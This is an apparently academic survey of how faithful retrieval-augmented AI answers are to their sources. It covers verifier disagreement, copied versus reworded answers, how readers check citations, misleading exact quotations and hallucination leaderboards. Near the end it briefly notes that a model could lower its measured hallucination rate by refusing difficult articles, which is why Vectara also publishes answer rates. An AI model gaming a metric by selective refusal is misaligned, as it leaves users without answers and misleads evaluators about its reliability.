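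The claims have no human labels, so the audit can't show which verifier was more accurate. Goyal and colleagues treat the claims that both flagged as a conservative sign that some content is unsupported. But the true rate could be below 8.7%, because both verifiers could have rejected the same accurate paraphrases. Reddit Answers is also hard to verify because it rewrites and merges many informal comments, and a stronger judge might have done better.

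The ranking of topics varied less between the two verifiers than the rates did. Claims about finance had the highest unsupported rate under both, at 37.5% and 13.5%.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

The disagreement also appears outside Reddit. Godbole and Jia tested five verifiers on 14 sets of human-labelled claims. The two best, the same 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and GPT-4 Turbo, had almost identical balanced accuracy (77.4% and 76.2%). But on five of the sets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of the two were flagged by both.

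Two verifiers can be equally accurate but tend toward opposite errors. On a set of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse. A developer using GPT-4 Turbo would therefore measure a lower error rate than one using MiniCheck, even if both tested the same system.

The verifiers' mistakes also depended on how many words a claim shared with the source. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared many words with it, such as the false tablet size. They also tended to reject supported claims that shared few, such as the reworded dialysis warning. The verifiers are much better tools than ROUGE, but they have a milder form of the weakness that makes ROUGE useless for measuring unsupported content.

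This bias affects comparisons between copied and generated answers. A verifier biased against paraphrase will tend to overstate the errors of a system that writes in plain language, and it may miss the error when another system copies most of a sentence but changes one number.

Long documents are a further problem because some verifiers can read only a few hundred words at a time and have to split them. When Godbole and Jia made MiniCheck do this, it more often rejected claims whose words came from different parts of the document. This matters because combining distant passages is one of the main reasons for having a model write the answer.

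### Doubtful labels and changing judges

All of these accuracy figures assume that the human labels are right. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and inspected 344 that language models had flagged as suspicious. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all 1,749) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). In one ambiguous example, a statement about the "Red Devils" was supported only if the reader knew that this is a nickname for Manchester United. Others depended on whether 1,000.3 can be rounded to 1,000.

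Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine verifiers, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The procedure may favour language models somewhat, since people reviewed only the labels that differed from such models' outputs. Seo and colleagues left the four models used to select these labels out of the ranking, but other language models may produce similar outputs.

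Some labels measure the wrong thing. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) warns that a benchmark can fail to distinguish agreement with a reference text from factual correctness. Splitting answers into smaller claims doesn't solve this, because labeling each claim still requires a definition of "supported".

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) shows how much the definition of unsupported content can matter. Its author labelled 20 answers to questions that the supplied text covered only in part. RAGAS gave all 20 less than a perfect score, including five that the author considered clean, so it matched the labels on 15. It counted advice, arithmetic on figures in the text and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. By that standard, "no more than one tablet a day" could fail because it depends on a division that the leaflet doesn't do. The author's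 own judge matched 19 of the 20 labels, but replacing the model behind it with a stronger one found many more added claims and changed how the two models under test compared.

RAGAS did much better in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), where its scores for 50 answers correlated at 0.83 with human ratings. The two experts who rated the answers correlated at 0.96 with each other. The questions came from standard question-answering datasets and usually had a short answer in the text, which may partly explain the better result. The choice of judge model still mattered, as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave scores within 0.10 of each other for only 66% of another 80 answers.

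### A cheap detector against trained ones

All the verifiers so far need training for the task or a capable judge. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested a signal that needs neither. If a sentence comes from the source, a language model should find it much more predictable with the source in view than without it. For a sentence y, the signal is

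gap(y) = (1/|y|) · Σₜ [log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎, c) − log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎)],

where yₜ is the sentence's t-th token, y₍<t₎ is the text before it and c is the source. A small gap is a reason for suspicion. The measure takes in any finished answer, so it works even if a company keeps the model that wrote it private.

In the velmorin answer, the leaflet would make the kidney limit far more predictable. It would make "100" less predictable but would still make "Each tablet contains" and "mg of velmorin" more so. Because the gap is an average, those correct words could hide the error in "100". Bouke describes a similar weakness: an unsupported sentence on the right topic can escape detection because it is still affected by the source.

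The table compares this detector with two stronger ones. The scores are AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen unsupported sentence than to a randomly chosen supported one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short-answer questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-free gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
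| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language-model judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

All three detectors did worst on short-answer questions. Bouke's explanation is that a model can often produce a short factual answer from memory, so removing the source changes little. But these questions also had the longest sources, and the detectors often processed only part of them. A trained version of the signal scored 0.800 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, so the question-answering format alone doesn't explain the low scores.

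With a small model, the training-free detector scored 0.717 on RAGTruth and used about 1/47 of the judge's computation. MiniCheck, a trained verifier, was far more accurate and needed only about 1.7 times as much computation as the small detector. The training-free detector therefore seems most useful where no trained verifier suits the language or subject.

Judging sentences separately also helps. When Bouke scored each RAGTruth answer by its most suspicious sentence instead of the average of its sentences, the AUC for detecting answers with any unsupported content rose from 0.736 to 0.814. Averaging can hide one unsupported sentence among several supported ones.

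### Ranking, flagging and certifying

The measures are good enough to compare systems if the differences are large and every system is checked with the same measure. Godbole and Jia found that MiniCheck misjudged 20% of pairs of systems and GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26%. Every error was either a difference that the human labels did not show or a failure to detect one that they did, and neither verifier put the worse system clearly ahead.

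Small differences in score are less trustworthy. Tamber and colleagues ranked ten models by human annotations and compared the result with the automatic rankings. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the wrong order and HHEM put 16 in the wrong order. A faithfulness ranking also needs a measure of usefulness alongside it, because a model that copied the whole article would rank first.

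Estimating absolute rates requires a sample of human labels from the same kind of material. Godbole and Jia found that, on answers to web search questions, MiniCheck's estimates of a system's error rate were wrong by 14.4 percentage points on average. Adjusting its threshold on labelled answers from one system reduced the error for the other systems to 3.4 points. Choosing the threshold that gave the best balanced accuracy made the estimates worse.

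The measures also suit flagging text for human review, as Bouke recommends. A reviewer with time for 50 sentences will find more errors by checking the 50 most suspicious than by checking 50 chosen at random. Bouke warns against blocking text automatically, since a silent filter can suppress correct statements and lead people to stop checking.

Certifying a single answer is much harder. Suppose a medical service produces 1,000 answers, 50 of which contain unsupported content, and its check is as accurate as FaithJudge was on FaithBench. The check would catch about 41 of the 50 but also flag about 126 sound answers, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be right. About nine of the roughly 833 answers that passed would still contain unsupported content, which lowers the rate from one in 20 to about one in 90. But a patient who reads one of those nine has no way of knowing it, and the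 service can't count on that error rate when the questions or documents change.

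## What users gain and lose as answers move away from the source's words

A patient who can't rely on an automatic check has to compare the answer with its sources. This is easy when the answer is copied, but a copied answer may be three sentences from a leaflet that the patient still has to do some arithmetic to use. Worledge and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off by having people rate and check answers at every point on their five-point scale. Their study is the most direct human comparison of copied and generated answers so far.

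### Which tool people choose when the stakes are high

The study began with a survey of 200 people, split evenly among four generations from Gen Z to baby boomers. Respondents chose a tool for a personal medical issue, a tax return, a friendly game of trivia, and explaining a complicated science topic to a niece in third grade. Among people who had used both search engines and chatbots, most preferred search engines for high-stakes questions and chatbots for research-intensive tasks with less at stake. They valued search engines for reliability, variety of sources and knowing where an answer came from, and chatbots for convenience and personalised answers.

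The survey also offered a hybrid of the two, such as Perplexity, as an option, but Worledge and colleagues left it out of the results because few people had used one. The comparison is therefore with chatbots that give no sources, which makes it rather dated. In July 2025, Ouyang and Narechania collected answers from nine AI systems for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), and ChatGPT's answers contained an average of 9.5 references.

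### Seven systems, one set of quotations

Worledge and colleagues used 480 questions of four kinds in their main experiment. The first kind were real Google searches, and the second were searches with "Explain to a third-grader" in front. The third required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the fourth were consumers' medical questions, with passages from WebMD. The researchers had to search Google to find sources for the first two kinds, while the other two came with passages meant to contain the answer.

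To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers built five versions of each answer from the same source quotations. The extractive version was a list of snippets of about 1,000 characters each. For the quoted version, GPT-4 answered in word-for-word quotations, and the researchers kept whichever of ten attempts had the fewest unquoted words. GPT-4 then wrote the other three versions from the quoted answer, without seeing the snippets again. One paraphrased the answer, one condensed it to something the quotations entailed, and one improved it by adding information.

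In one of the other two systems, GPT-4 answered from memory and Google's Vertex software then looked for supporting sources. The other was the public version of Google's Gemini in August and September 2024, which also found at least some of its citations after writing.

Thirty-one Amazon Mechanical Turk raters who had passed a screening test scored answers from 1 to 3 for fluency and usefulness. They were also timed as they judged whether the citations supported each sentence. The researchers divided each rater's times by that rater's average for quoted sentences, so that slow readers would not distort the comparison. Only 14 of the 31 checked the citations of Gemini and of GPT-4 with Vertex.

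### Usefulness, support and checking time

Perceived usefulness rose as answers moved away from the source's words, by as much as 200% between the snippets and GPT-4 with Vertex. That percentage is hard to take literally, because on a scale from 1 to 3 the average can triple only if every list of snippets scores 1 and every GPT-4 answer scores 3. The snippets were also a weak form of copying, since they ran to 236 words per answer and the rating instructions penalised irrelevant detail. A system that copied only the relevant sentences might have scored much higher. The raters had no special expertise and did not check whether answers were correct, so a convincing but false answer could get the top score.

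The table shows answer length and citations for the other six systems. The first four coverage figures are calculated from the study's counts of unsupported sentences, and the last two are averages the study reported.

| System | Words per answer | Citation coverage | Citations per cited sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% | 1.90 |
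| Abstractive | 38 | 76% | 1.75 |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 43.4% | 3.14 |
| Gemini | 48 | 15.0% | 1.00 |

Worledge and colleagues report that coverage fell by as much as 50% across the scale, but rewording explains little of that drop. From the quoted to the entailed version, answers became two fifths shorter, but coverage fell by only about five points. It fell another nine points in the abstractive version, where GPT-4 was told to add information and the definition allows uncited claims. Coverage fell most with the two systems that added citations after writing their answers. Most of their unsupported sentences (68% for GPT-4 with Vertex and 84% for Gemini) had no citation at all, so many of those claims may have been true.

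Citation precision was 95% to 100% for the five versions that started from chosen evidence, and significantly lower for the other two. In about 70% of the wrong citations the researchers examined from those two, the source shared keywords with the sentence but did not support it. For example, an answer about the purpose of plain English cited a style guide for International Organization for Standardization documents.

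These results seem to conflict with Saxena and colleagues' finding that adding citations in a second pass improved coverage. But in this experiment GPT-4 wrote its answers without any sources, and Gemini never gave a sentence more than one citation. The experiment therefore shows the value of having evidence before writing more clearly than it shows when best to add citations.

Starting from evidence left more questions unanswered when the evidence had to come from a Google search. The five reference versions gave no answer to 44 of 300 such questions, mostly because the search had failed, while GPT-4 with Vertex declined 4 and Gemini declined 13. When the datasets supplied the passages, the reference versions answered all 300 questions, while GPT-4 with Vertex declined 28 and Gemini declined 42.

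Raters took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and up to three times as long for the most freely worded answers. Even when the sources fully supported a sentence, checking took longer the more it was reworded, so bad citations were not the only cause. However, the guidelines stated that every quotation was word-for-word, so raters only had to check the context. Readers can save that time only if the system guarantees that its quotations are exact and they know about the guarantee.

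The times are also per sentence, and the entailed answers had little more than half as many sentences as the quoted ones. Whole entailed answers took about as long to check as quoted answers, or longer, so the slowdown was smaller per answer than per sentence. Paraphrase looks like the worst trade-off of the five, because the answers were as long as the quoted ones, took longer to check and were only somewhat more useful.

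### Where quotation serves badly

One question was whether the directors of *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and the 2006 film *Joy Division* came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four quotations, which identified Enrique Dawi as an Argentine director and Reg Traviss as a British one, but did not answer the question. The paraphrase reworded the quotations at greater length and did not answer it either. The entailed answer began with "No" and gave both nationalities in one sentence.

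Another asked how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar. The quoted answer contained nine quotations, including instructions for pricking a finger and putting the blood on a test strip. The entailed answer condensed them into four sentences and was much easier to read, but it dropped the remark that patients may need to check "throughout the day", which was the closest thing in the quotations to a daily frequency.

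Quotation also failed when the source's style didn't suit the reader. For example, an answer about the Episcopal Church, written for a third-grader, quoted a sentence about its "bicameral General Convention".

Worledge and colleagues examined quoted answers that missed the top rating for usefulness. Among these, 52.5% of the answers that required several facts gave the premises without the conclusion, 72% of the answers for third-graders were in an unsuitable style, and 80% of the medical answers were too long. The entailed versions of these answers got the top rating 90% of the time, and the paraphrased versions 65%.

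Quotation nevertheless did best on medical questions. Only 25 of 129 quoted medical answers missed the top rating, compared with 40 of 131 answers to ordinary searches. One likely reason is that WebMD already writes for patients. Quoting a hospital's internal guidelines would probably work less well.

Worledge and colleagues recommend copied or quoted text for high-stakes work when the sources are already in a usable form, such as finding documents for a lawyer who will write the argument. For simplifying a medical record or a contract, they recommend paraphrased or entailed text that an expert still checks. They acknowledge that no version was both highly useful and easy to verify in this second situation, which the family asking about velmorin also faces. They also suggest quoting only the most important parts of an answer and writing the rest freely.

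### Rewording and faithfulness in summaries

Earlier research on summaries isolated the risk of rewording more cleanly by varying how much a model copied and having people judge the results. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2022) sorted the training examples for a headline-writing task into four groups by the share of each headline's words that came from the article. They trained a copy of the language model BART on each group and another on all the examples. Three people then judged whether each model's headlines for 200 articles were faithful.

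| Model | Words taken from the article | Judged faithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the most reworded quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Trained on the most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Trained on everything | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Selector | 68.4% | 86.0% |

In the first four rows, faithfulness rises with copying. Ladhak and colleagues used those rows as a baseline for judging other methods, because a developer can make almost any system look more faithful by having it copy more. Two published methods for improving faithfulness scored higher than the ordinary model but no higher than this baseline at the same level of copying.

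The selector in the last row did beat the baseline. It compares one headline from each of the four models and picks the most reworded one that an automatic checker accepts as faithful. Its headlines copied fewer of the article's words than the ordinary model's and were more often faithful. When human judgements replaced the checker, faithfulness reached 98.0% with only 63.6% of the words copied. So at least one of the four headlines was faithful for nearly every article, and the remaining difficulty was identifying it.

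Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied the wording of a single trained model instead. Their software multiplies the probability of a summary by

2^(−n²/h²)

for each copied fragment of n words, where h sets the strength of the penalty. With h at 4, copying four words in a row halves the probability, and copying eight in a row cuts it to a sixteenth. Two separate fragments of four words cut it only to a quarter, so the model has most reason to break up long copied phrases.

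One example is an article about a giant panda cub that made its public debut in a five-minute live stream. Two moderately reworded summaries were correct, but the most reworded one incorrectly described the cub as being born that Wednesday, in a birth that lasted five minutes.

Dreyer and colleagues measured how much summaries reworded their source articles, on a scale from 0% for pure copying to 100% for no shared wording. People judged 10,200 of the summaries for agreement with the article. Summaries from a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles were factual 94.8% of the time at 9.7% rewording and 76.7% of the time at 70.8%. Factuality also depended heavily on the training data. At 50% rewording, the CNN and Daily Mail model's summaries were factual 84.4% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a model trained on BBC summaries.

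Another pair of models suggests that how often a model makes errors when rewording depends on its training. Both were trained on the same news summaries, but one was given only the first 500 words of the source articles and the other the first 800. The 500-word model was less factual at every level of rewording. Its training summaries more often included details from the text it wasn't given, so it learned to write details that weren't in its input.

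### Comparisons with newer models

BART is now old, and GPT-4, which wrote most of the answers in the Worledge study, came out in 2023. Newer studies examine parts of the same question and mostly find the same trade-off, though a weaker one.

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary cited answers with answers from prompts that encouraged copying. One prompt allowed the model only to select and reorder source sentences. Another had the model write an answer, review it for copying, relevance and fluency, and revise it. With DeepSeek-V3, the average faithfulness score was 74.6 for ordinary cited answers, 91.0 for reordered sentences and 88.9 for revised answers. On an automatic measure of fluency, the reordered sentences scored worse than the ordinary cited answers, and the revised answers scored better.

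The size of that gain is doubtful because the faithfulness scores came from automatic verifiers, including MiniCheck, whose bias against paraphrase favours copying. *BLooP* (2026) offers better evidence because people rated the output. It describes a method that makes language models copy more when they summarise. Faithfulness improved substantially, and the raters found no loss of readability.

Having a model reason more before it writes does not reliably keep its text faithful to the source. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) tested eight reasoning strategies and three reasoning models on eight datasets. Prompting a model to reason step by step often brought its summaries closer to the reference texts but could make them less faithful. Allowing the reasoning models to reason at greater length did not reliably help and sometimes reduced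 factual consistency.

Newer models may also be more faithful partly because they copy. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that human researchers used more new wording in very short summaries of scientific abstracts than any of the language models did, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1. A comparison of faithfulness between current and older models would need to control for copying, as Ladhak and colleagues did.

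In the clinical test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, made 401 claims that came with a real quotation but were not fully supported by it. Of these, 347 added something that the quotation did not contain. Another 40 made a recommendation sound stronger, as when "should" becomes "must", 9 applied a recommendation to too many patients, and 5 presented an association as a cause. The last three kinds of error distort the source's meaning, and they occurred in about 8% of all the model's claims with quotations.

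Support rates were lower in the clinical study than those Worledge and colleagues found for entailed answers in 2024, but the clinical test was stricter. Its judge saw only the quotation, while the 2024 raters could also use the surrounding text to decide whether a quotation supported a sentence.

### Whether readers catch the errors

Faster checking helps only people who check, and Worledge and colleagues did not measure whether citations helped anyone notice a false answer. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to use nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references in each system, yet their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is small, but *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on source links.

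A system can instead put the evidence next to the answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people AI-generated answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages copied from it, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

| Evidence shown | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted |
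| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Copied passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Generated explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups differed greatly in the kind of mistake they made. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, these averages imply that people caught roughly 74% of the wrong answers with the full article, 81% with copied passages and only 41% with an explanation. Irons and colleagues confirm that the explanation group was significantly worse at spotting errors. That group also trusted the AI that gave the answers more.

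The test put generated explanations at a disadvantage because the prompt asked the model to justify every answer, including the false ones. If the model had been asked to weigh the evidence, its explanations might have misled fewer people. In *Show me the evidence*, people could see the evidence alongside an explanation, and the explanations did not necessarily lead them to accept wrong answers. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, people who had the whole text seemed to judge it more accurately than people who had copied passages, though the difference could have been due to chance.

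Pointing readers to the right words can also save time. In *HoT* (2025), people spent nearly 25% less time judging an answer when highlights linked its reasoning to facts in the question. But very precise citations can be harder for models to produce. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a citation F1 of 0.398 when it had to cite single sentences and 0.677 when it could cite larger units. Larger units give the reader more text to search, and the paper does not settle which makes checking easier overall.

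## How a word-for-word answer can still mislead

A reader who checks an answer against copied passages relies on them to represent the source fairly. A passage can match its source exactly and still give a false impression, because the match covers only the copied words. *RCMN* (2026), a study of public discourse, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one that the evidence and context warrant, whether or not its statements are literally true. One cause it lists is authentic content in the wrong context, which is the main danger with copying.

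### Five problems in copied summaries

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often this happens in extractive summaries. They collected 16 systems' summaries of the same 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Two of the researchers and two computer science students labelled the 1,600 summaries and found at least one of five types of problem in 484 of them (30.3%).

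| Problem | Share of summaries | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong reference: a word such as "that" or "she" points to something else than in the article | 3.9% | Climbers leave rubbish on Mount Everest, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans a clean-up. The summary omits the rubbish, so the team seems to be going because most climbers fail to reach the top. |
| Missing reference: the word points to nothing clear | 15.4% | "Its website" could belong to a gas company or to the regulator that fined it. |
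| Wrong link: two pieces of text connect falsely | 1.1% | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs into "to clean up the trash", but they died trying to climb the mountain. |
| Missing link: a connection has lost its other half | 10.7% | A summary opens with "But they do leave their trash", with nothing before the "but". |
| Other misleading content | 4.9% | A summary suggests that football players and wrestlers won a steak-eating contest. A 124-pound woman beat them. |

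Only wrong references and wrong links make a summary state something the article doesn't support, and together they affected at most 5% of the summaries. Missing references and links mostly leave the reader unsure what the text means, and Zhang, Wan and Bansal consider them less severe. The last category is subjective. At least one annotator applied it to 149 summaries, but both applied it to only 79, and the 4.9% counts only those 79. If only unsupported statements are counted, copying was much safer than generating. Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite an earlier finding that about 30% of generated summaries of such articles contained something the article didn't support.

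Some of the missing links made summaries misleading as well as confusing. One article mentioned early news reports that a family's newborn girls were the first all-female quintuplets born in the US, then corrected those reports. The summary kept only "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets", presenting the mistaken claim as fact.

The number of problems depended heavily on how a system selected text. Taking the first three sentences of each article produced about 5 problems per 100 summaries. Picking sentences from anywhere in the article to match a human-written summary produced 63, and picking pieces of sentences for the same purpose produced 104.

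The number of errors also depends on what annotators look for. In *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020), Huang, Cui and colleagues checked four extractive systems on 150 articles from the same collection. They found no inaccuracies, probably because they were looking for misstated or invented content, not lost context. But they counted 185 to 309 omissions of key points per system. BART, the best of the generative systems they tested, had 115 omissions and two inaccuracies.

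Automatic checks were poor at finding the five problems. The table shows how well five existing metrics correlated with the human labels.

| Metric | Correlation with all problems combined |
| --- | --- |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.04 |
| DAE | 0.05 |
| FactCC | 0.11 |
| QuestEval | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 |

FactCC was trained on examples in which every sentence copied from the source counted as faithful. DAE checks the grammatical links between words within a sentence, but these problems arise between sentences. Zhang, Wan and Bansal built the ExtEval metric, which checks for pronouns and linking words that have lost their context and for differences in sentiment. It scored 0.54 overall but only 0.04 on the "other misleading content" category. The test did not include newer verifiers such as MiniCheck, but a verifier that checks sentences one at a time cannot detect a false connection between them.

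These systems, which date from 2004 to 2022, produced summaries rather than answers. A summary combines sentences from across an article, while an answer may need only one. The annotators also read each summary as continuous text. A system that lists its passages as separate quotations gives readers less reason to connect them, which should prevent many of the wrong references and links but not the missing ones. The problems also occur outside news. In a quick check of 23 extractive summaries of medical papers, Zhang, Wan and Bansal found nine such problems.

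### Later evidence from answers

Tests on answers are scarcer, and their results are mixed. Worledge and colleagues found only 3 imprecise citations among 1,383 in their quoted answers, and in all three the quotation was out of context. One answer about property rights in India quoted "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". On the source page, this was one of two statements in a multiple-choice question, and students had to decide which were correct. (It happens to be true.)

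That rate is about 0.2%, far below 30%, but it leaves out most of the problems in the summaries. When asked who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, the system quoted a sentence beginning "From 2007 to 2012, she had a recurring role as Colleen Donaghy" and never named the actress. The quotation is accurate and supports the sentence it appears in, so it would pass a test of citation precision. Also, GPT-4 chose these quotations, and it is much stronger than any of the 16 summarisers.

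In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared Google's featured snippets, which are passages extracted from web pages, with its AI Overviews, which are generated. They ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025, and 322 returned both. The two answers were inconsistent in 32.3% of those cases, or 40.7% when annotators compared only the text that Google had highlighted.

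An inconsistency between two answers doesn't show which one was wrong. Direct contradictions were rare, at 1.8% of full answers, and some of the other inconsistencies seem to reflect lost context more than disagreement. For example, the Overview said babies can start eating cereal at about 6 months. The snippet listed cereal among the foods a child can eat by 7 or 8 months, which is compatible with starting at 6.

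In other cases the difference was a safety condition. The Overview on ice cream in pregnancy specified pasteurised milk and no raw egg, while the snippet covered ice cream only as a sugary food. For a search on whether brie is unsafe in pregnancy, the answer was that women should avoid mould-ripened soft cheeses with a white coating, but Google highlighted only the description of the cheeses and left out "should avoid".

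### Two invented examples

The first example uses the invented velmorin leaflet again. Suppose someone asks, "How many velmorin tablets can my father take in a day?" The father has severe kidney disease, but the question doesn't mention it because the person asking has no idea that it matters. The system copies this sentence:

> Adults may take one tablet up to three times a day.

The kidney limit is in the next sentence of the leaflet. If the father follows only the copied sentence, he may take three times the dose allowed for him. Yet the quotation is exact, the link leads to the right leaflet, and citation precision and coverage are both 100%. Even the choice of sentence was reasonable, since nothing in the question suggested a kidney problem.

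*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a useful test for fact-checking, in which missing context is a problem only if including it would change the verdict on a claim. By this test, leaving out the exception is a problem for the father, because it changes his answer, but not for a healthy adult who asks the same question and gets the same sentence. Software that has only the question and the leaflet can't tell the two people apart, so it is safer to show every exception to a dose.

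The second example is from an equally invented court opinion about a driver who signed a release, an agreement to give up legal claims:

> Mercer contends that the release is broad. It covers every injury arising from the work, including those a driver discovers later. We disagree. The release covers only injuries that the driver knew of when signing.

The last sentence is the holding, the court's ruling on the legal question. The second sentence is still Mercer's argument, although "Mercer contends" appears only in the first. If a lawyer asks whether the release covers injuries a driver discovers later, an extractor could easily choose the second sentence, which shares more words with the question than the holding does. A lawyer who quoted that sentence as the holding would be quoting a real case accurately but attributing to the court the opposite of what it decided.

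### Bad sources, hidden conflicts and missing answers

A passage quoted with its full context can still mislead if the document is wrong or out of date. Lexis+ AI, for example, applied an abortion test that had been overruled. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) gives the example of a system that cites projections from a decades-old source when a patient probably wants current figures. Copying the whole sentence may help slightly, because it keeps any wording that marks the figures as a forecast, but the document's date may not appear near it.

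When sources disagree, a system that shows only one passage hides the disagreement. In the Google audit, readers could have noticed the inconsistencies because the snippet and the Overview were on the same page. Another 168 result pages showed a snippet without a visible Overview to compare it with.

Systems can also miss an answer that their sources contain. The versions that Worledge and colleagues built from source quotations declined to answer after a Google search in 44 cases, and in about 12 of those the sources did address the question. Extractors also miss relevant passages, as the test on research papers showed. An empty result can mislead, because someone who asks whether dialysis patients can take velmorin and gets nothing back may conclude that the leaflet contains no warning.

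A correct snippet can also mislead when the question rests on a false premise. Google reported in 2022 that a search for "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln" had returned a snippet with the correct date of Lincoln's assassination. It said an update had reduced the number of snippets shown for such questions by 40%.

### Which repairs avoid new wording

The simplest fix is to show the text around each passage and highlight the copied words. This adds no generated wording, and it would work for both invented examples, since the kidney limit and "We disagree" each come in the next sentence. But it makes answers longer, which is probably one reason raters found the long snippets in the study by Worledge and colleagues less useful than quoted answers. A hurried reader may also read only the highlighted words.

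Extracting whole paragraphs or sections works in a similar way. Recski and colleagues tried two prompts with Mistral Small, one of which encouraged it to select whole paragraphs of evidence. With that prompt, the model captured 49% of the reference spans completely, up from 18%, but its precision fell from 40% to 34%. This seems a good trade for a drug dose or a court ruling, because irrelevant text wastes some of the reader's time but a missing exception could do real harm.

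Neither repair helps when the missing context is far from the quoted text. If the kidney limit appeared two pages later in the leaflet, under "Warnings", the system could show the entire dosing section and still mislead the father. A developer who knows the documents could require every answer about a dose to include the warnings section. That would make answers even longer, but every word would still come from the leaflet.

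Resolving pronouns requires changing the text. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines its task as rewriting a sentence so that a reader can understand it out of context, while preserving its meaning. Zhang, Wan and Bansal tried a minimal version, a program that replaced the misleading word with the article's first mention of what it referred to, and it fixed 16 of 28 wrong references. The inserted words all come from the article, but a wrong name could produce a false statement that the article never makes.

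*A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents* (Newman, Soldaini and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to rewrite snippets in three steps. The models generate questions about what is unclear, answer them, and then rewrite the snippet. The models of the time did the rewriting easily but had trouble with the first two steps. Because the models generate text, they may add unsupported content. Marking every insertion, as editors do with square brackets, limits this risk because the reader can see which words to check.

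In the court example, resolving the pronoun by replacing "It" with "The release" would make the answer more misleading. The sentence would then make complete sense by itself, and the reader would lose the only sign that something came before it.

Google described a check for conflicting sources that compares the short answer above a snippet with other high-quality pages. The company said this had meaningfully improved the short answers but gave no figures. Checking for consensus may work well for a question like how long sunlight takes to reach Earth, Google's example. It suits law less well, because one recent decision can overrule many older ones that agree.

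A system could instead show the conflicting passages side by side, each with its source and date. A model would have to judge whether passages conflict, and a mistake could hide a relevant passage but not invent one. Explaining why the passages differ, or which applies to the reader, would often require sentences that neither source contains.

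## How often current models go beyond their sources

Copied passages seldom contain outright falsehoods, but the size of this advantage over generated answers depends on how often current models go beyond their sources. That rate varies with the task. If the kidney patient's daughter uploads the velmorin leaflet, the model only has to stay within that document, but if she types only her question, the model has to find a source, cite it and report its contents correctly.

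In late-2025 tests of the first task, well-known models failed between about 3% and 31% of the time, depending on the model and the test. On a deliberately hard test of the second task, the best system got about 30% wrong, and most did far worse.

### Staying within a supplied document

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has run a public leaderboard for the first task since 2023. Each model receives an article and instructions to summarise it using nothing else, without making inferences, in at most 20% of the original length. The company's verifier, HHEM, then gives every summary a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is

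hallucination rate = (summaries that score below 0.5) / (articles the model summarised).

The hallucination rate excludes refusals, so a model could lower its rate by declining difficult articles. Suppose a model hallucinates on 100 of 1,000 articles, a rate of 10%. If it had refused 80 of those 100, its rate would be 20/920, or about 2%. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, which would be 92% in this example. Its list of the top 25 includes only models that summarised at least 95%.

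The first version of Vectara's leaderboard used 1,000 articles. As models improved, the best ones reached nearly identical scores, and in late 2025 Vectara replaced the collection with one of over 7,700. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara classifies about half of them as high-complexity. Its examples include a first-person news article about panic attacks (easy) and a manual explaining which pins on a chip control how a device starts up (hard).

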